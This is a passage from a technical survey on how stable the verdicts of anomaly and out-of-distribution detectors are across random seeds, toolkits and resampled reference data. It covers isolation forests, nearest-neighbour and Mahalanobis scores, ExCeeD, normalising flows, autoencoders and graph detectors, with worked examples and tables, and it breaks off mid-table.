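RIFT, their own method, links all the inputs into one tree using the shortest possible total length of links, and scores an input by how large those links appear from its position. The exact version uses no random numbers and has nearly the same mean AUROC as the isolation forest, so on average a deterministic detector need not be much less accurate. However, the exact version becomes impractical on large datasets. The ensemble version can handle them, but took 10 to 30 times as long as an isolation forest on data with many features.

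### Eleven implementations on 73 datasets

Ahmed and Neamtiu (2022) tested isolation forests, robust covariance, one-class SVMs and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around an input with the density around its neighbours. They ran scikit-learn, MATLAB and R versions 30 times each on each of 73 datasets with known anomalies. The table gives the number of datasets on which at least two of the 30 runs disagreed.

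| Algorithm | scikit-learn | MATLAB | R |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest | 72 | 71 | 0 |
| Robust covariance | 59 | 14 | not tested |
| One-class SVM | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Local outlier factor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes these figures as shares of runs, but they are shares of datasets. The test is also strict, because a detector fails on a dataset if a single verdict differs in any of 435 pairs of runs. The isolation forest failed on over 97% of datasets in two toolkits, so its verdicts vary between runs on nearly every dataset, but the variation may be small.

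Two of the low numbers are misleading. R's isolation forest uses the same seed every time, and when Ahmed and Neamtiu varied the seed in later work, runs differed on 43 of 54 datasets. MATLAB's robust covariance flagged nothing in any run on 53 of the 73 datasets, so its runs on those datasets necessarily agreed. It varied on 14 of the other 20. The study doesn't explain why MATLAB's one-class SVM varied when the other two did not.

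The largest swing in F1 score, from 0 to 0.48, came from scikit-learn's isolation forest on the wine dataset. The worst run caught no anomalies, while the best caught 70% of them. On the musk dataset, every run caught every anomaly, but precision ranged from 0.18 to 0.47. A gate built from the worst of those runs would raise about 4.6 false alarms for each real anomaly, compared with about 1.1 for the best.

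These results are the extremes of a large experiment and aren't typical. The detectors were also fitted to data that contained the anomalies, which made up about 7% of the inputs in a typical dataset, whereas a gate's reference set should contain few or none.

The study mostly used default settings in old versions of the software: scikit-learn 0.21.1, MATLAB R2021a and R 4.1.3. The most relevant defaults have hardly changed in scikit-learn, whose current documentation for *IsolationForest* still lists 100 trees, up to 256 inputs per tree and no fixed seed. Seldon's *Isolation Forest*, part of a library for monitoring deployed models, has the same default number of trees and sample size. So does Weka's *IsolationForest*, but its seed defaults to 1, so runs are identical unless users change it.

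According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.IsolationForest*, the forest in version 0.21 flagged the top 10% of inputs by default. Since version 0.22 it has flagged every input that scores above 0.5. The musk results can't come from the 10% rule, because it flags a fixed number of inputs, so every run that caught all the anomalies would have the same precision. Ahmed and Neamtiu seem to have used the 0.5 threshold, so their results for scikit-learn's forest probably still apply to its current defaults.

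### When toolkits disagree about the same algorithm

Ahmed and Neamtiu also measured agreement between toolkits, separately from whether each toolkit repeats its own results. For isolation forests, the average ARI between two toolkits was between 0.31 and 0.41, where 1 means identical verdicts and 0 means chance-level agreement. On one medical dataset, the lowest accuracy over 30 runs was 0.98 for MATLAB's forest, while the highest was 0.86 for R's and 0.73 for scikit-learn's.

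More runs would not remove these differences between toolkits, because they come from different code and defaults. The local outlier factor is the clearest example, because it uses no random numbers and each toolkit gives the same results on every run. Yet the average ARI between R and either of the other toolkits was about zero. R compared each input with five neighbours and flagged scores above 1, while MATLAB used 20 neighbours and a threshold of 2. When Ahmed and Neamtiu later matched the settings, the ARI between toolkits rose to about 0.9. An owner who moves a gate to another toolkit has therefore changed the training recipe, even if the algorithm has the same name, and needs to test the gate again.

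### Searching for settings that agree

*DEANOMALYZER* (Ahmed and Neamtiu, 2023) presents a tool that searches for settings that reduce a detector's variation between runs. The tool runs the detector ten times with the default settings and calculates the average adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the runs. It then raises one setting by a step. If the ARI improves, it keeps raising that setting, and if not, it tries lowering it. It keeps the best value and moves on to the next setting. This takes far fewer runs than trying every combination, but it can miss the best one.

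The opening example is vertebral, a medical dataset with 240 inputs. Two runs of scikit-learn's forest with default settings disagreed on 14 of them, or 5.8%, with an ARI of 0.63. With 240 inputs, every tree uses the whole dataset, so the disagreement came entirely from the random splits. The tool's main fix was to use 512 trees instead of 100, after which the ARI was 1. The extra trees alone would reduce the random error by a factor of only √5.12, or about 2.3, so roughly six disagreements should remain. The perfect agreement is probably due partly to luck or to other settings that the search changed.

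The tool has a second mode, for data with known anomalies, which rejects any change that lowers the F1 score. The table gives the average ARI between runs, followed by the average F1 score, over 54 datasets.

| Implementation | Default | Search for agreement | Search that protects F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest, scikit-learn | 0.783 / 0.294 | 0.938 / 0.294 | 0.840 / 0.308 |
| Isolation forest, MATLAB | 0.839 / 0.260 | 0.943 / 0.245 | 0.881 / 0.298 |
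| Isolation forest, R | 0.983 / 0.260 | 0.992 / 0.279 | 0.989 / 0.291 |
| Robust covariance, scikit-learn | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.93 / 0.26 | 0.91 / 0.28 |
| One-class SVM, MATLAB | 0.105 / 0.127 | 0.896 / 0.258 | 0.778 / 0.288 |

(For MATLAB's isolation forest, "default" means flagging 10% of inputs. The real default is to flag none, which is perfectly stable and useless.)

Choosing settings for agreement alone can make a detector worse. It lowered the average F1 of MATLAB's forest by about 6%. The average for scikit-learn's forest didn't change, but F1 fell on 23 datasets and rose on 30. Protecting F1 during the search avoids this, but agreement improves less. The F1 gains in the last column are probably too high, because the search used the same labels to choose the settings and to measure the result.

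R's isolation forest was already stable with its default of 500 trees. Having five times scikit-learn's default number of trees should cut the random error by a factor of only 2.2, so R's other defaults probably help too.

### More trees for a gate, and what they leave unrepaired

Adding trees is the easiest fix for a gate's owner. The number of inputs whose verdict changes is roughly proportional to the random error, so reducing the 5.8% disagreement on vertebral to 1% should take about 34 times as many trees, or 3,400. Szalai and Horváth's forest of 100 trees took 0.12 seconds on 7,200 inputs, so 3,400 trees would take about four seconds. The extra trees also slow each verdict, which could matter for a gate that checks every output of a busy system.

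No single number of trees is enough for every dataset. Cortes recommends 200 as safer than 100, because AUROC was still rising at 100 trees on many datasets. For random forests, a related method that classifies labelled data, *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?* (2026) reports that the number needed ranges from tens to thousands. It is better to add trees until copies of the detector disagree on acceptably few verdicts.

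Extra trees also can't remove the variation that comes from new data. For one input, let μ(*D*) be the average path length that infinitely many trees would give on reference set *D*, and σ²(*D*) the variance between single trees. If the owner retrains on a freshly drawn reference set, the variance of the average path length is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar h)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(D)]}{t}+\operatorname{Var}[\mu(D)]$$

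Only the first term shrinks as *t* grows. *SIRUS* (2019), which extracts simple rules from random forests, uses the same decomposition to show that adding trees can't make the rules more stable when the data change.

Copies of a detector can agree and still be wrong. *Extended Isolation Forest* (2018) shows that a standard isolation forest's scores for points far from the normal data can depend on how those points line up with the feature axes, because every split runs parallel to an axis. Zheng and colleagues conclude that isolation forests are less sensitive than a nearest-neighbour detector to anomalies in the middle of the data. They also derive the exact path length that infinitely many trees would give for data with one feature.

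Suppose the reference set is 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The 6 is the odd one out because it is three units from its nearest neighbour, while every other input is one unit from its own. Zheng and colleagues' formula gives a path length of 3.23 for the 6 but only 2.94 for the 0 and the 12, so both of these ordinary inputs score as more anomalous than the 6. If a gate flags the two highest scores, then with enough trees every copy will flag the 0 and the 12 and let the 6 through, whatever the seed.

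## Density-based and distance-based detectors

In the reference set 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12, a detector that measures distances to neighbours would flag the 6 that the isolation forest misses. Most density-based and distance-based detectors use no random numbers, so they give the same verdicts every time if the data and settings are fixed. A different sample of normal data could still change some of those verdicts.

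### Four ways to score an input

A *k-nearest-neighbour* detector stores the reference set and scores an input by its distance to the *k*th closest reference input. With *k* = 2, the 6 scores 3, because its two closest neighbours (3 and 9) are both three units away. The 0 scores 2. (Members of the reference set don't count as their own neighbours here.)

A *kernel density estimate* puts a small bell curve on each reference input and adds the curves up. For *n* reference inputs with one feature, the estimated density at *x* is

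$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

where *K* is the bell curve and *h* its width. A low density means a high anomaly score. With a width of 1, the density at the 0 is about 33 times the density at the 6. A much larger width would blur the two groups together and hide the gap.

The *local outlier factor* (LOF) compares the density around an input with the density around its neighbours, so it can tolerate a group of normal inputs that is sparse throughout. It starts with the reachability distance from *x* to a neighbour *o*, which is either the actual distance or *o*'s distance to its own *k*th neighbour, whichever is larger. The local density ℓ(*x*) is 1 divided by the average reachability distance to the *k* neighbours, and

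$$\text{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\frac{\ell(o)}{\ell(x)}$$

With *k* = 2, the 6 has an average reachability distance of 3, and its neighbours have 1.5 each. Its LOF is therefore 3/1.5 = 2, while every other input has an LOF of 1.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the mean μ, in standard deviations, and allows for correlations between features through their covariance matrix Σ:

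$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

The agent monitor of Naagarajan and Streif uses a simpler version that ignores the correlations. In the example, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 4.4, so the 6 scores 0, the lowest possible score, and the 0 and the 12 get the highest score, about 1.4. A single mean suits data that form one group, but these data form two. If the owner knows about the groups, the detector can use a separate mean and standard deviation for each and score each point by its distance from the nearest group. The 6 is then four standard deviations from the mean of either group, while the 0 is only 1.3 from the mean of its own.

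### What zero seed variance leaves out

Ahmed and Neamtiu found no variation between runs of LOF, but some density-based and distance-based detectors do vary. Some large systems speed up the neighbour search with a randomly built index, and the results of a Mahalanobis detector with robust covariance depend on its random starts.

Identical runs show only that the detector repeats its calculation on the same data. The variance formula for isolation forests has one term from the random trees and one from the reference set, and a deterministic detector removes only the first. If the sample above had also included a 5 and a 7, the nearest-neighbour score of the 6 would have been 1 instead of 3, and the 6 would have looked more normal than the 0.

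### Verdict instability

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much out-of-distribution (OOD) scores, which are meant to flag inputs unlike the training data, depend on the reference sample. A frozen neural network turned each image into a vector of 768 numbers. The score was the distance from this vector to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for images unusually close to the mean of the whole reference set.

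Collecting hundreds of new reference sets would be expensive, so Lee and Kang used the bootstrap. They drew images at random from the existing set, with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. Each class kept its original number of images. They repeated this 200 times, recalculating the means and the scores each time. An input's verdict instability, *T*, is the standard deviation of its 200 scores.

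They also derived a formula that predicts *T* without any resampling. Let *z* be the input's vector, μ the nearest class mean, *r* the distance between them, and *u* the direction from the mean to the input, as a vector of length 1. A redrawn reference set moves the mean by a small amount δ, and the new distance is

$$\lVert z-\mu-\delta\rVert=\sqrt{r^2-2r\,u^\top\delta+\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\approx r-u^\top\delta$$

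When the mean moves slightly, the change in its distance *r* from the input depends almost entirely on how far it moves along the line between them. If *r* is 10, moving the mean 0.1 towards the input reduces the distance by 0.1, while moving it 0.1 perpendicular to that line increases the distance by only about 0.0005.

The next step is to find how much the mean moves along that line. If Σ is now the covariance matrix of the class, its reference points have variance σ² = *u*ᵀΣ*u* in the direction *u*. The mean of *n* independent points has 1/*n* of the variance of a single point, so

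$$T\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

An input's instability is the spread of its class in the input's direction, divided by the square root of the number of reference points in that class. The full formula has a second term for the penalty, but 94% of inputs in the skin-lesion data described below had no penalty.

*T* becomes useful to a gate's owner when combined with the distance between the score *s* and the threshold *t*. If the redrawn scores roughly follow a bell curve around *s*, then

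$$\Pr(\text{verdict flips})\approx\Phi\left(-\frac{|s-t|}{T}\right)$$

where Φ(*a*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *a*. Suppose an input scores 0.1 above the threshold and its class has a spread of 2 in its direction. With 400 reference points, *T* = 2/√400 = 0.1, and the chance of a flip is Φ(−1), or about 16%. With only 80 points, *T* is 0.22 and the chance is 33%. Reducing it to 1% would take about 2,200 points.

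These figures assume that the current score lies at the centre of the scores from redrawn reference sets. If 16% of reference sets give one verdict and 84% the other, two detectors built from separate samples disagree on the input 27% of the time. The formula also keeps the threshold fixed, but an owner who collects new data would normally reset it, which adds its own sampling error.

### How well the formula fits

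Lee and Kang compared predicted and measured instability on four image collections. The squared correlation, R², ranged from 0.82 to 0.97, and the typical measured value was within 5% of the predicted one, with no fitted parameters. The fit was weakest on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs from which they used 50 classes as normal. About 8% of the redraws there changed which class mean was nearest, a change the simple formula ignores. Allowing for such changes raised R² from 0.82 to 0.92.

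The formula predicts that inputs close to a rare class are less stable. Lee and Kang tested this on DermaMNIST, a skin-lesion dataset with 80 reference images of its rarest lesion type and 4,693 of its most common. When they replaced each class's count in the formula with the average count and changed nothing else, the R² fell from 0.923 to 0.276.

Rare lesions may also look different from common ones, so this test alone can't separate the effect of the count from that of the lesion type. Lee and Kang therefore used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and assigned the counts at random. Ignoring the counts again caused a large drop, from 0.776 to 0.261. They also fitted each class twice, once with 400 images and once with 100. The formula predicts that instability doubles with 100 images, and for the median class it rose by a factor of 1.96. The formula is less accurate when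 a class has fewer than about 30 images.

A gate with a large reference set can therefore still give unstable verdicts on some inputs. If the rarest and most common lesion types have equal spread, the formula implies that results for inputs near the rarest type are 7.7 times as unstable as for those near the most common. An owner with a limited budget for normal data may gain more by collecting examples of rare but normal behaviour than by adding more of the common kinds.

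### The strangest inputs often have the steadiest scores

Lee and Kang found that, by most common detectors' scores, inputs that look more unusual tend to get more reliable verdicts. They ranked inputs from CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by 11 standard anomaly scores and compared each ranking with *T*. Nine of the scores, including the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, tended to be higher where *T* was lower. The other two estimate how spread out the data are around an input rather than how far the input is from the data.

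The shape of the normal data explains this. For example, a cigar-shaped class might have 400 reference points, with a spread of 5 along its length and 1 across it. An input beyond the tip then has *T* = 5/√400 = 0.25, and an input off to the side has *T* = 1/√400 = 0.05. Normal images mostly differ from their class mean along a few long axes. Images from unrelated collections differ from it in many directions at once, and the class has little spread in most of them.

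This matters when an owner uses the anomaly score to decide which verdicts to withhold and send to a person. Lee and Kang set aside the highest-scoring inputs, from none to half of them, and measured the average *T* of the rest. The table compares this average with the average after setting aside inputs at random. A positive number means the remaining inputs were less stable than those left by random selection.

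| Score used to set inputs aside | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spread of neighbour distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
| Local dimension of the data | −5.6% | −6.8% | −19.7% |
| Energy (from a classifier's outputs) | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Low confidence of a classifier | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

The losses on the two photograph collections were small, but they occurred with all ten seeds. The classifier-based scores did better on skin lesions because they partly reflect how common a class is, and rare classes are the unstable ones. To check a score in advance, an owner can calculate *T* from the formula and see whether it rises or falls with the score. This check predicted the sign of all 15 results in the table.

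"Worse than random" refers here to instability, not errors. On CIFAR-100, setting aside images on which the classifier had low confidence cut its average error rate on the remaining images to about a third of the rate when images were set aside at random. Setting aside images based on the spread of their neighbour distances, which did best for stability, gave an error rate 29% higher than random choice.

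*T* measures how far a score moves, so the table doesn't show how many of a gate's verdicts flip, which also depends on the distance to the threshold. Lee and Kang also compared all 11 scores with the instability of their own simple detector. They didn't resample a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour detector to measure how much its scores move. Still, an owner who wants to find fragile verdicts should look for a small |*s* − *t*|/*T*, not a high anomaly score.

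A detector can also be stable but wrong. The single-mean Mahalanobis detector wrongly gives the 6 a very low score, and it would keep doing so with larger samples from the same two groups, because their overall mean stays near 6. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty from limited data shrinks as data accumulate, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist, so low uncertainty can't show that an input is normal.

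### ExCeeD

Lee and Kang's formula applies to distances from a class mean. ExCeeD, a method by Perini and colleagues, works with any detector and needs only the training scores and the share γ of them that the threshold flags. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (Perini and Davis, 2023) builds on ExCeeD.

Take an input with score *s*, and let ψ be the share of the *n* training scores at or below *s*. ExCeeD estimates the probability that a newly drawn training score would also be at or below *s* as

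$$p=\frac{1+n\psi}{2+n}$$

which is close to ψ but never exactly 0 or 1. Now imagine drawing *n* new training scores and setting the threshold again. The input gets a flag if more than *n*(1 − γ) of the new scores are at or below its own, and the probability of this is

$$P(\text{flag}\mid s)=\sum_{i=n(1-\gamma)+1}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Suppose a detector has 1,000 training scores and flags the top 1%.

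| Training scores above the input's | Current verdict | Chance of a flag after a redraw | Chance that the verdict survives |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 5 | Flag | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | Pass | 34% | 66% |
| 15 | Pass | 4% | 96% |
| 20 | Pass | 0.3% | 99.7% |

Perini and Davis convert this probability into a confidence, |2*P* − 1|, which is 0 when both verdicts are equally likely and 1 when the verdict is certain to stay the same. They prove that confidence is low only for scores in a band around the threshold, and that this band narrows as the training set grows. They propose sending inputs whose scores fall in this band to a person.

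ExCeeD keeps the input's score fixed and varies the threshold, while Lee and Kang's formula does the reverse. Collecting new normal data changes both, so either method alone can understate the chance that the verdict flips. Even an input whose verdict looks stable under both methods may still deserve a direct check. The owner can do this by refitting the detector and its threshold on many resampled reference sets and counting how often the verdict changes. For nearest-neighbour detectors, smaller samples drawn without replacement are better because duplicates distort the distances to neighbours.

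### Learned densities

A *Gaussian mixture* describes normal data as a weighted sum of several bell-shaped clouds and scores an input by its density under that sum. The usual fitting algorithm starts from a rough clustering of the data, then alternates between estimating how strongly each point belongs to each cloud and moving the clouds to fit their points. Each step improves the fit, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so a random start adds seed variance to the variation that comes from the data.

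In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) show why a formula based on one fitted copy may be inadequate here. They fitted mixtures to 100,000 points from a known distribution, then tested whether new points were compatible with the fit. When they allowed only for small errors around the fitted solution, the test worked with up to about 20,000 new points, but with 200,000 it often flagged ordinary fitting error as a real fault in the model. When they instead estimated the error by refitting the mixture from fresh starts on simulated data, the test still worked at 200,000. An owner of such a detector should therefore retrain it to measure its stability.

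A *normalising flow* is a neural network that learns a reversible transformation *g* from the data to a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of an input follows from the density *q* of the transformed point and the amount by which *g* stretches or squeezes the space around the input:

$$p(x)=q(g(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|$$

The anomaly score is −log *p*(*x*). The density is exact for the trained network, but another seed gives another network.

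Bhavishya, Rasineni and Immadi (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events*, trained a flow on 378,278 particle collisions from the CMS detector at CERN, each described by 61 measurements. They repeated the training with different seeds and compared three copies. Each copy's top 0.1% contained 379 collisions.

| Copies compared | Overlap of the top 0.1% | Collisions on only one list (per list) | Rank correlation |
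|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default and seed 42 | 88.1% | 45 | 0.963 |
| Default and seed 123 | 90.5% | 36 | 0.964 |
| Seeds 42 and 123 | 92.9% | 27 | 0.955 |

If a gate blocked the top 0.1%, switching from the default copy to seed 42 would change 90 verdicts, or 0.024% of the total. The new copy would let through 45 of the 379 collisions that the old one blocked, about 12%, and block 45 others. The pair with the lowest rank correlation had the highest overlap in flagged events, so the correlation was a poor guide to agreement on those events.

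The score distributions also shifted. At one score, the share of collisions scoring higher differed by 6.9 percentage points between the default copy and the seed 123 copy. An owner who retrains a flow should therefore not reuse the old copy's numerical threshold.

Three copies are too few to show how bad an unlucky seed could be. Bhavishya and colleagues also scored the same collisions they had trained on, and agreement on new ones could be lower. Because nobody knows which collisions are true anomalies, they couldn't calculate a miss rate. Other changes to the method had larger effects. For example, removing the measurements related to mass left a 72% overlap with the original list.

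Even a deterministic distance calculation has seed variance if its inputs come from a neural network that the owner retrains. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that anomaly detectors built on five separately trained networks performed very differently, although the networks classified normal images about equally well. The effect can also be small. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), the detection results of a detector that estimates density from a network's internal features had a standard deviation of only 0.001 to 0.002 over three seeds. Lee and Kang kept their network frozen, so *T* does not include this source of variance.

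### Separately trained models and unfamiliar inputs

Normal data constrain a learned density most where examples are plentiful, so separately trained copies of a model might agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Their disagreement would then be a sign of an anomaly. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) point out in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* that training leaves a flow model largely unconstrained outside the range of its data. Even so, a standard flow model turns unfamiliar inputs into plausible outputs with little spread, so a single copy may give no sign of an anomaly. *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (2022) scores each input by how much several models disagree on it, measured as the standard deviation of its log-likelihood (the logarithm of its density).

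The copies can also make the same mistake. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) reports that a flow trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to its training images. A gate based on that likelihood would let the house numbers through. The paper proposes combining several generative models in a score that rewards a high average likelihood and penalises variation between the models.

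Averaging the models does not solve the problem. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) averaged the likelihoods of several flows and found that the gap between the photographs and the house numbers barely changed. Tsakonas and colleagues also judge that ensembles of generative models have had limited success in detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Agreement among trained models can also overstate their accuracy on normal data. Badaracco and colleagues trained ensembles of around 100 normalizing flows and used mixtures of their densities to represent the uncertainty. These mixtures captured only part of the fitting error, because the true density may not match any mixture of the trained flows.

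## Deep anomaly detectors

Normalising flows estimate a density directly, but most deep detectors train a neural network on a task that needs only normal data, then score each new input by how badly the network does on it. Ruff and colleagues point out that what makes a good training task is less clear here than in supervised learning, where labels define the goal. The lack of labelled anomalies is also the main reason to expect these detectors to vary with the seed.

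### Autoencoders and Deep SVDD

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder *e* compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder *d* rebuilds the input from that code. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average reconstruction error on *n* normal inputs:

$$L_{\text{AE}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-d(e(x_i))\rVert^2$$

The anomaly score of a new input is its reconstruction error. This works if the network learns to reconstruct only the kinds of input in its training data, and so reconstructs anomalies badly.

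Deep SVDD (support vector data description) uses a single network φ and a fixed point *c*, the centre. Training moves the network's outputs for normal inputs towards the centre:

$$L_{\text{SVDD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \varphi(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights *W* in each layer *l*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the centre *c*. The centre is usually the average output of the untrained network on the normal data, so it depends on the random starting weights. A network that sent every input to *c* would reduce the first term to zero and detect nothing. Designers try to rule this out, for example by removing the constant (bias) terms from each layer.

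### Why equal training losses allow different verdicts

Suppose a tank has three thermometers that always agree in normal operation, and an autoencoder compresses their readings into two numbers. One trained copy, A, stores the first two readings and uses the first to reconstruct the third. Another, B, stores the same two readings but uses the second to reconstruct the third. The table gives the reconstruction errors for A and B.

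| Readings | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Normal: 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First thermometer faulty: 5, 2, 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Second thermometer faulty: 2, 5, 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Third thermometer faulty: 2, 2, 5 | 9 | 9 |

With any threshold between 0 and 9, each copy catches two of the three faults, but they miss different ones. Both have zero training loss and zero error on any held-out normal data, so collecting more normal data would not reveal the difference. A third possible copy rebuilds the last reading as the average of the first two. Its errors on the three faults are 2.25, 2.25 and 9, so it could catch all three with a threshold between 0 and 2.25, but its training loss is also zero.

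The starting weights, the order of the data and any penalty on large weights all influence which copy training produces, but none of them depends on how well that copy detects faults. Labelled anomalies would help to choose between copies. One recorded fault in the first thermometer would be enough to reject copy B, but copy A would pass that check and still miss every fault in the second thermometer.

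Deep SVDD also leaves the mapping of anomalies unconstrained, because its loss depends only on where the network maps normal inputs. The problem can be more extreme in a large network. *A Feature Shuffling and Restoration Strategy for Universal Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an "identical shortcut" in transformers, networks in which each block adds a correction to its input. If every correction is zero, the network copies its input, which minimizes the reconstruction loss but also reconstructs every anomaly perfectly.

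### Thirty copies of a brain-scan detector

Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, measured how much the seed matters for a variational autoencoder (VAE). The encoder of a VAE turns each input into a small cloud of possible codes, *q*(*z*|*x*), and the decoder has to rebuild the input from a code *z* drawn from that cloud. Apart from a constant, the loss for one input is

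$$L_{\text{VAE}}=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\tfrac12\lVert x-d(z)\rVert^2\right]+\beta\,\text{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard Gaussian, and β sets the term's weight. A larger β keeps the codes of normal inputs closer together.

The detector was trained on 545 PET scans of 302 healthy people. To test it, Senellart and colleagues simulated the reduced brain metabolism typical of Alzheimer's disease in healthy scans, so they knew what each altered scan should look like without the disease. The detector marks where a scan differs from the network's reconstruction of it. This works best if the network reconstructs an altered scan as a healthy one.

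Across 30 seeds, the quality of these reconstructions varied widely. The standard deviation of average precision, which measures how well the detector ranks altered points above unaltered ones, was 3.3 points out of 100. In a smaller comparison over five seeds and data splits, the standard deviation was about 10% of the mean for average precision but only about 2% for the error on healthy scans, so the five detectors would have looked nearly identical to an owner who had only healthy scans.

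Choosing the settings with the lowest error on healthy scans would have selected the version with the lowest average precision of the seven that Senellart and colleagues compared.

They also looked for the cause of the variation between seeds. For each copy, they measured the distance between the latent codes of healthy scans and those of altered scans, then divided it by the distance between two sets of healthy scans. The result was at least 10 for every copy, and the copies with the smallest distances tended to produce the healthiest reconstructions. A detector can improve when its codes separate the two groups less because the decoder has learned only from healthy codes. If an altered scan's code lies far from those, nothing in training determines what the decoder produces.

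This link is a correlation shown in a scatterplot, but Senellart and colleagues also tried an intervention. Their Sparse VAE adds noise to each number in the code in proportion to its size, so the decoder has to produce healthy images from a wider region. The distance shrank, average precision on the milder simulated disease rose from 51 to 56, and its standard deviation over 30 seeds fell from 3.3 to 2.0. These changes are expected if the explanation is right, but the test is only partial because the added noise may also have changed other things.

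The effect may be smaller for a gate that judges whole scans. When Senellart and colleagues gave each scan a single score and compared 50 real patients with 50 healthy people, every version of the model had an AUROC of about 0.81.

### Twenty-five seeds on water-treatment data

*Unveiling the Flaws* (Koran, Hojjati and Armanfard, 2024) reports much larger swings in detectors for sensor readings over time. The researchers trained two detectors with default settings and seeds 1 to 25 on SWaT, a dataset from a water-treatment test plant that includes simulated attacks. The first, the Graph Deviation Network (GDN), learns which sensors depend on one another, predicts each sensor's next value, and scores the difference between prediction and reading. The second, MTAD-GAT, models links between sensors and between points in time.

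Three of the 25 GDN copies had an F1 score below 0.55, more than 25% away from the others. MTAD-GAT was even less stable. Some copies scored above 0.8 and others below 0.3, so someone who trained it once could conclude that it was a good detector or a useless one.

The F1 score depends on both the anomaly scores and the threshold, so these figures don't distinguish a badly trained network from a badly placed threshold. In one case that Koran and colleagues plotted, MTAD-GAT gave normal test data higher anomaly scores than the attacks. They point out that such a detector could still get a good F1 score with suitable post-processing.

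A change that raises a detector's average score can also make the score vary more between seeds. Koran and colleagues trained USAD, a detector based on autoencoders, with 25 seeds on raw sensor values and on values scaled to a common range. Scaling greatly raised the F1 scores but made them more variable. Seed variance can also distort comparisons between settings. GDN's F1 score fell by more than 5% when the input window grew from one time step to three, but changing only the seed often changed the score by that much.

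### Stable averages and unstable detectors

Lu and Yan trained 12 graph detectors on eight datasets, using five different splits of each and three seeds, for a total of 1,440 runs. They tested the final checkpoints on random halves of the test graphs. The mean AUROC over the 480 combinations of detector, dataset and split was 61.6, 61.7 and 61.6 out of 100 for the three seeds.

Individual detectors were far less steady. The standard deviation over three seeds, calculated separately for each detector on each division of each dataset, averaged 2.7 points. The largest was 17.65 points, for the detector GLocalKD when Lu and Yan chose its checkpoint using held-out normal graphs. With three runs, a standard deviation that large means the best and worst runs were at least 30 points apart.

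The averages are stable because the deviations cancel out. If 480 independent results each have a standard deviation of 2.7, their average has one of only 2.7/√480, or about 0.12. A gate's owner has one detector and one kind of data, so nothing cancels. (Some of the spread comes from GPU arithmetic, since most of the GPU detectors could give different results even with a fixed seed.)

Lu and Yan also tested whether a good stopping point in one run is also good in another. They used the test labels to find the best checkpoint in one run, then took the checkpoint from the same epoch of a run with another seed. The table gives the gain in AUROC points over the final checkpoint for some detectors.

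| Detector | Same run | Another seed |
|---|---:|---:|
| InfoGraph with one-class SVM | 7.04 | 6.34 |
| GLocalKD | 5.31 | 4.20 |
| CVTGAD | 5.43 | 1.32 |
| GOOD-D | 4.35 | −0.83 |
| SIGNET | 3.37 | −2.69 |
| Mean of all 12 | 5.32 | 2.55 |

About half of the average gain carried over. For InfoGraph, earlier checkpoints seem to be better in general, so an owner could reasonably stop training early every time. For GOOD-D and SIGNET, using a stopping point taken from another copy was worse than training to the end. An owner who has picked a checkpoint using labelled anomalies can't assume that the same epoch will suit the next copy.

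### Detectors attached to a classifier

Many out-of-distribution detectors need no training of their own because they use the outputs or internal features of a classifier trained on normal inputs. Their seed variance comes mainly from retraining that classifier.

Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained an image classifier (a ResNet) on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. Its accuracy varied little across seeds, with a mean of 92.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 points. They also trained a text classifier, starting from the language model BERT, on news articles with eight seeds, and used science and technology articles as anomalies. Its accuracy was 97.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. The table gives the standard deviation of each detector's AUROC in points, and then the gap between the best and worst seed.

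| Detector | Photos vs house numbers | Photos vs CIFAR-100 | News articles |
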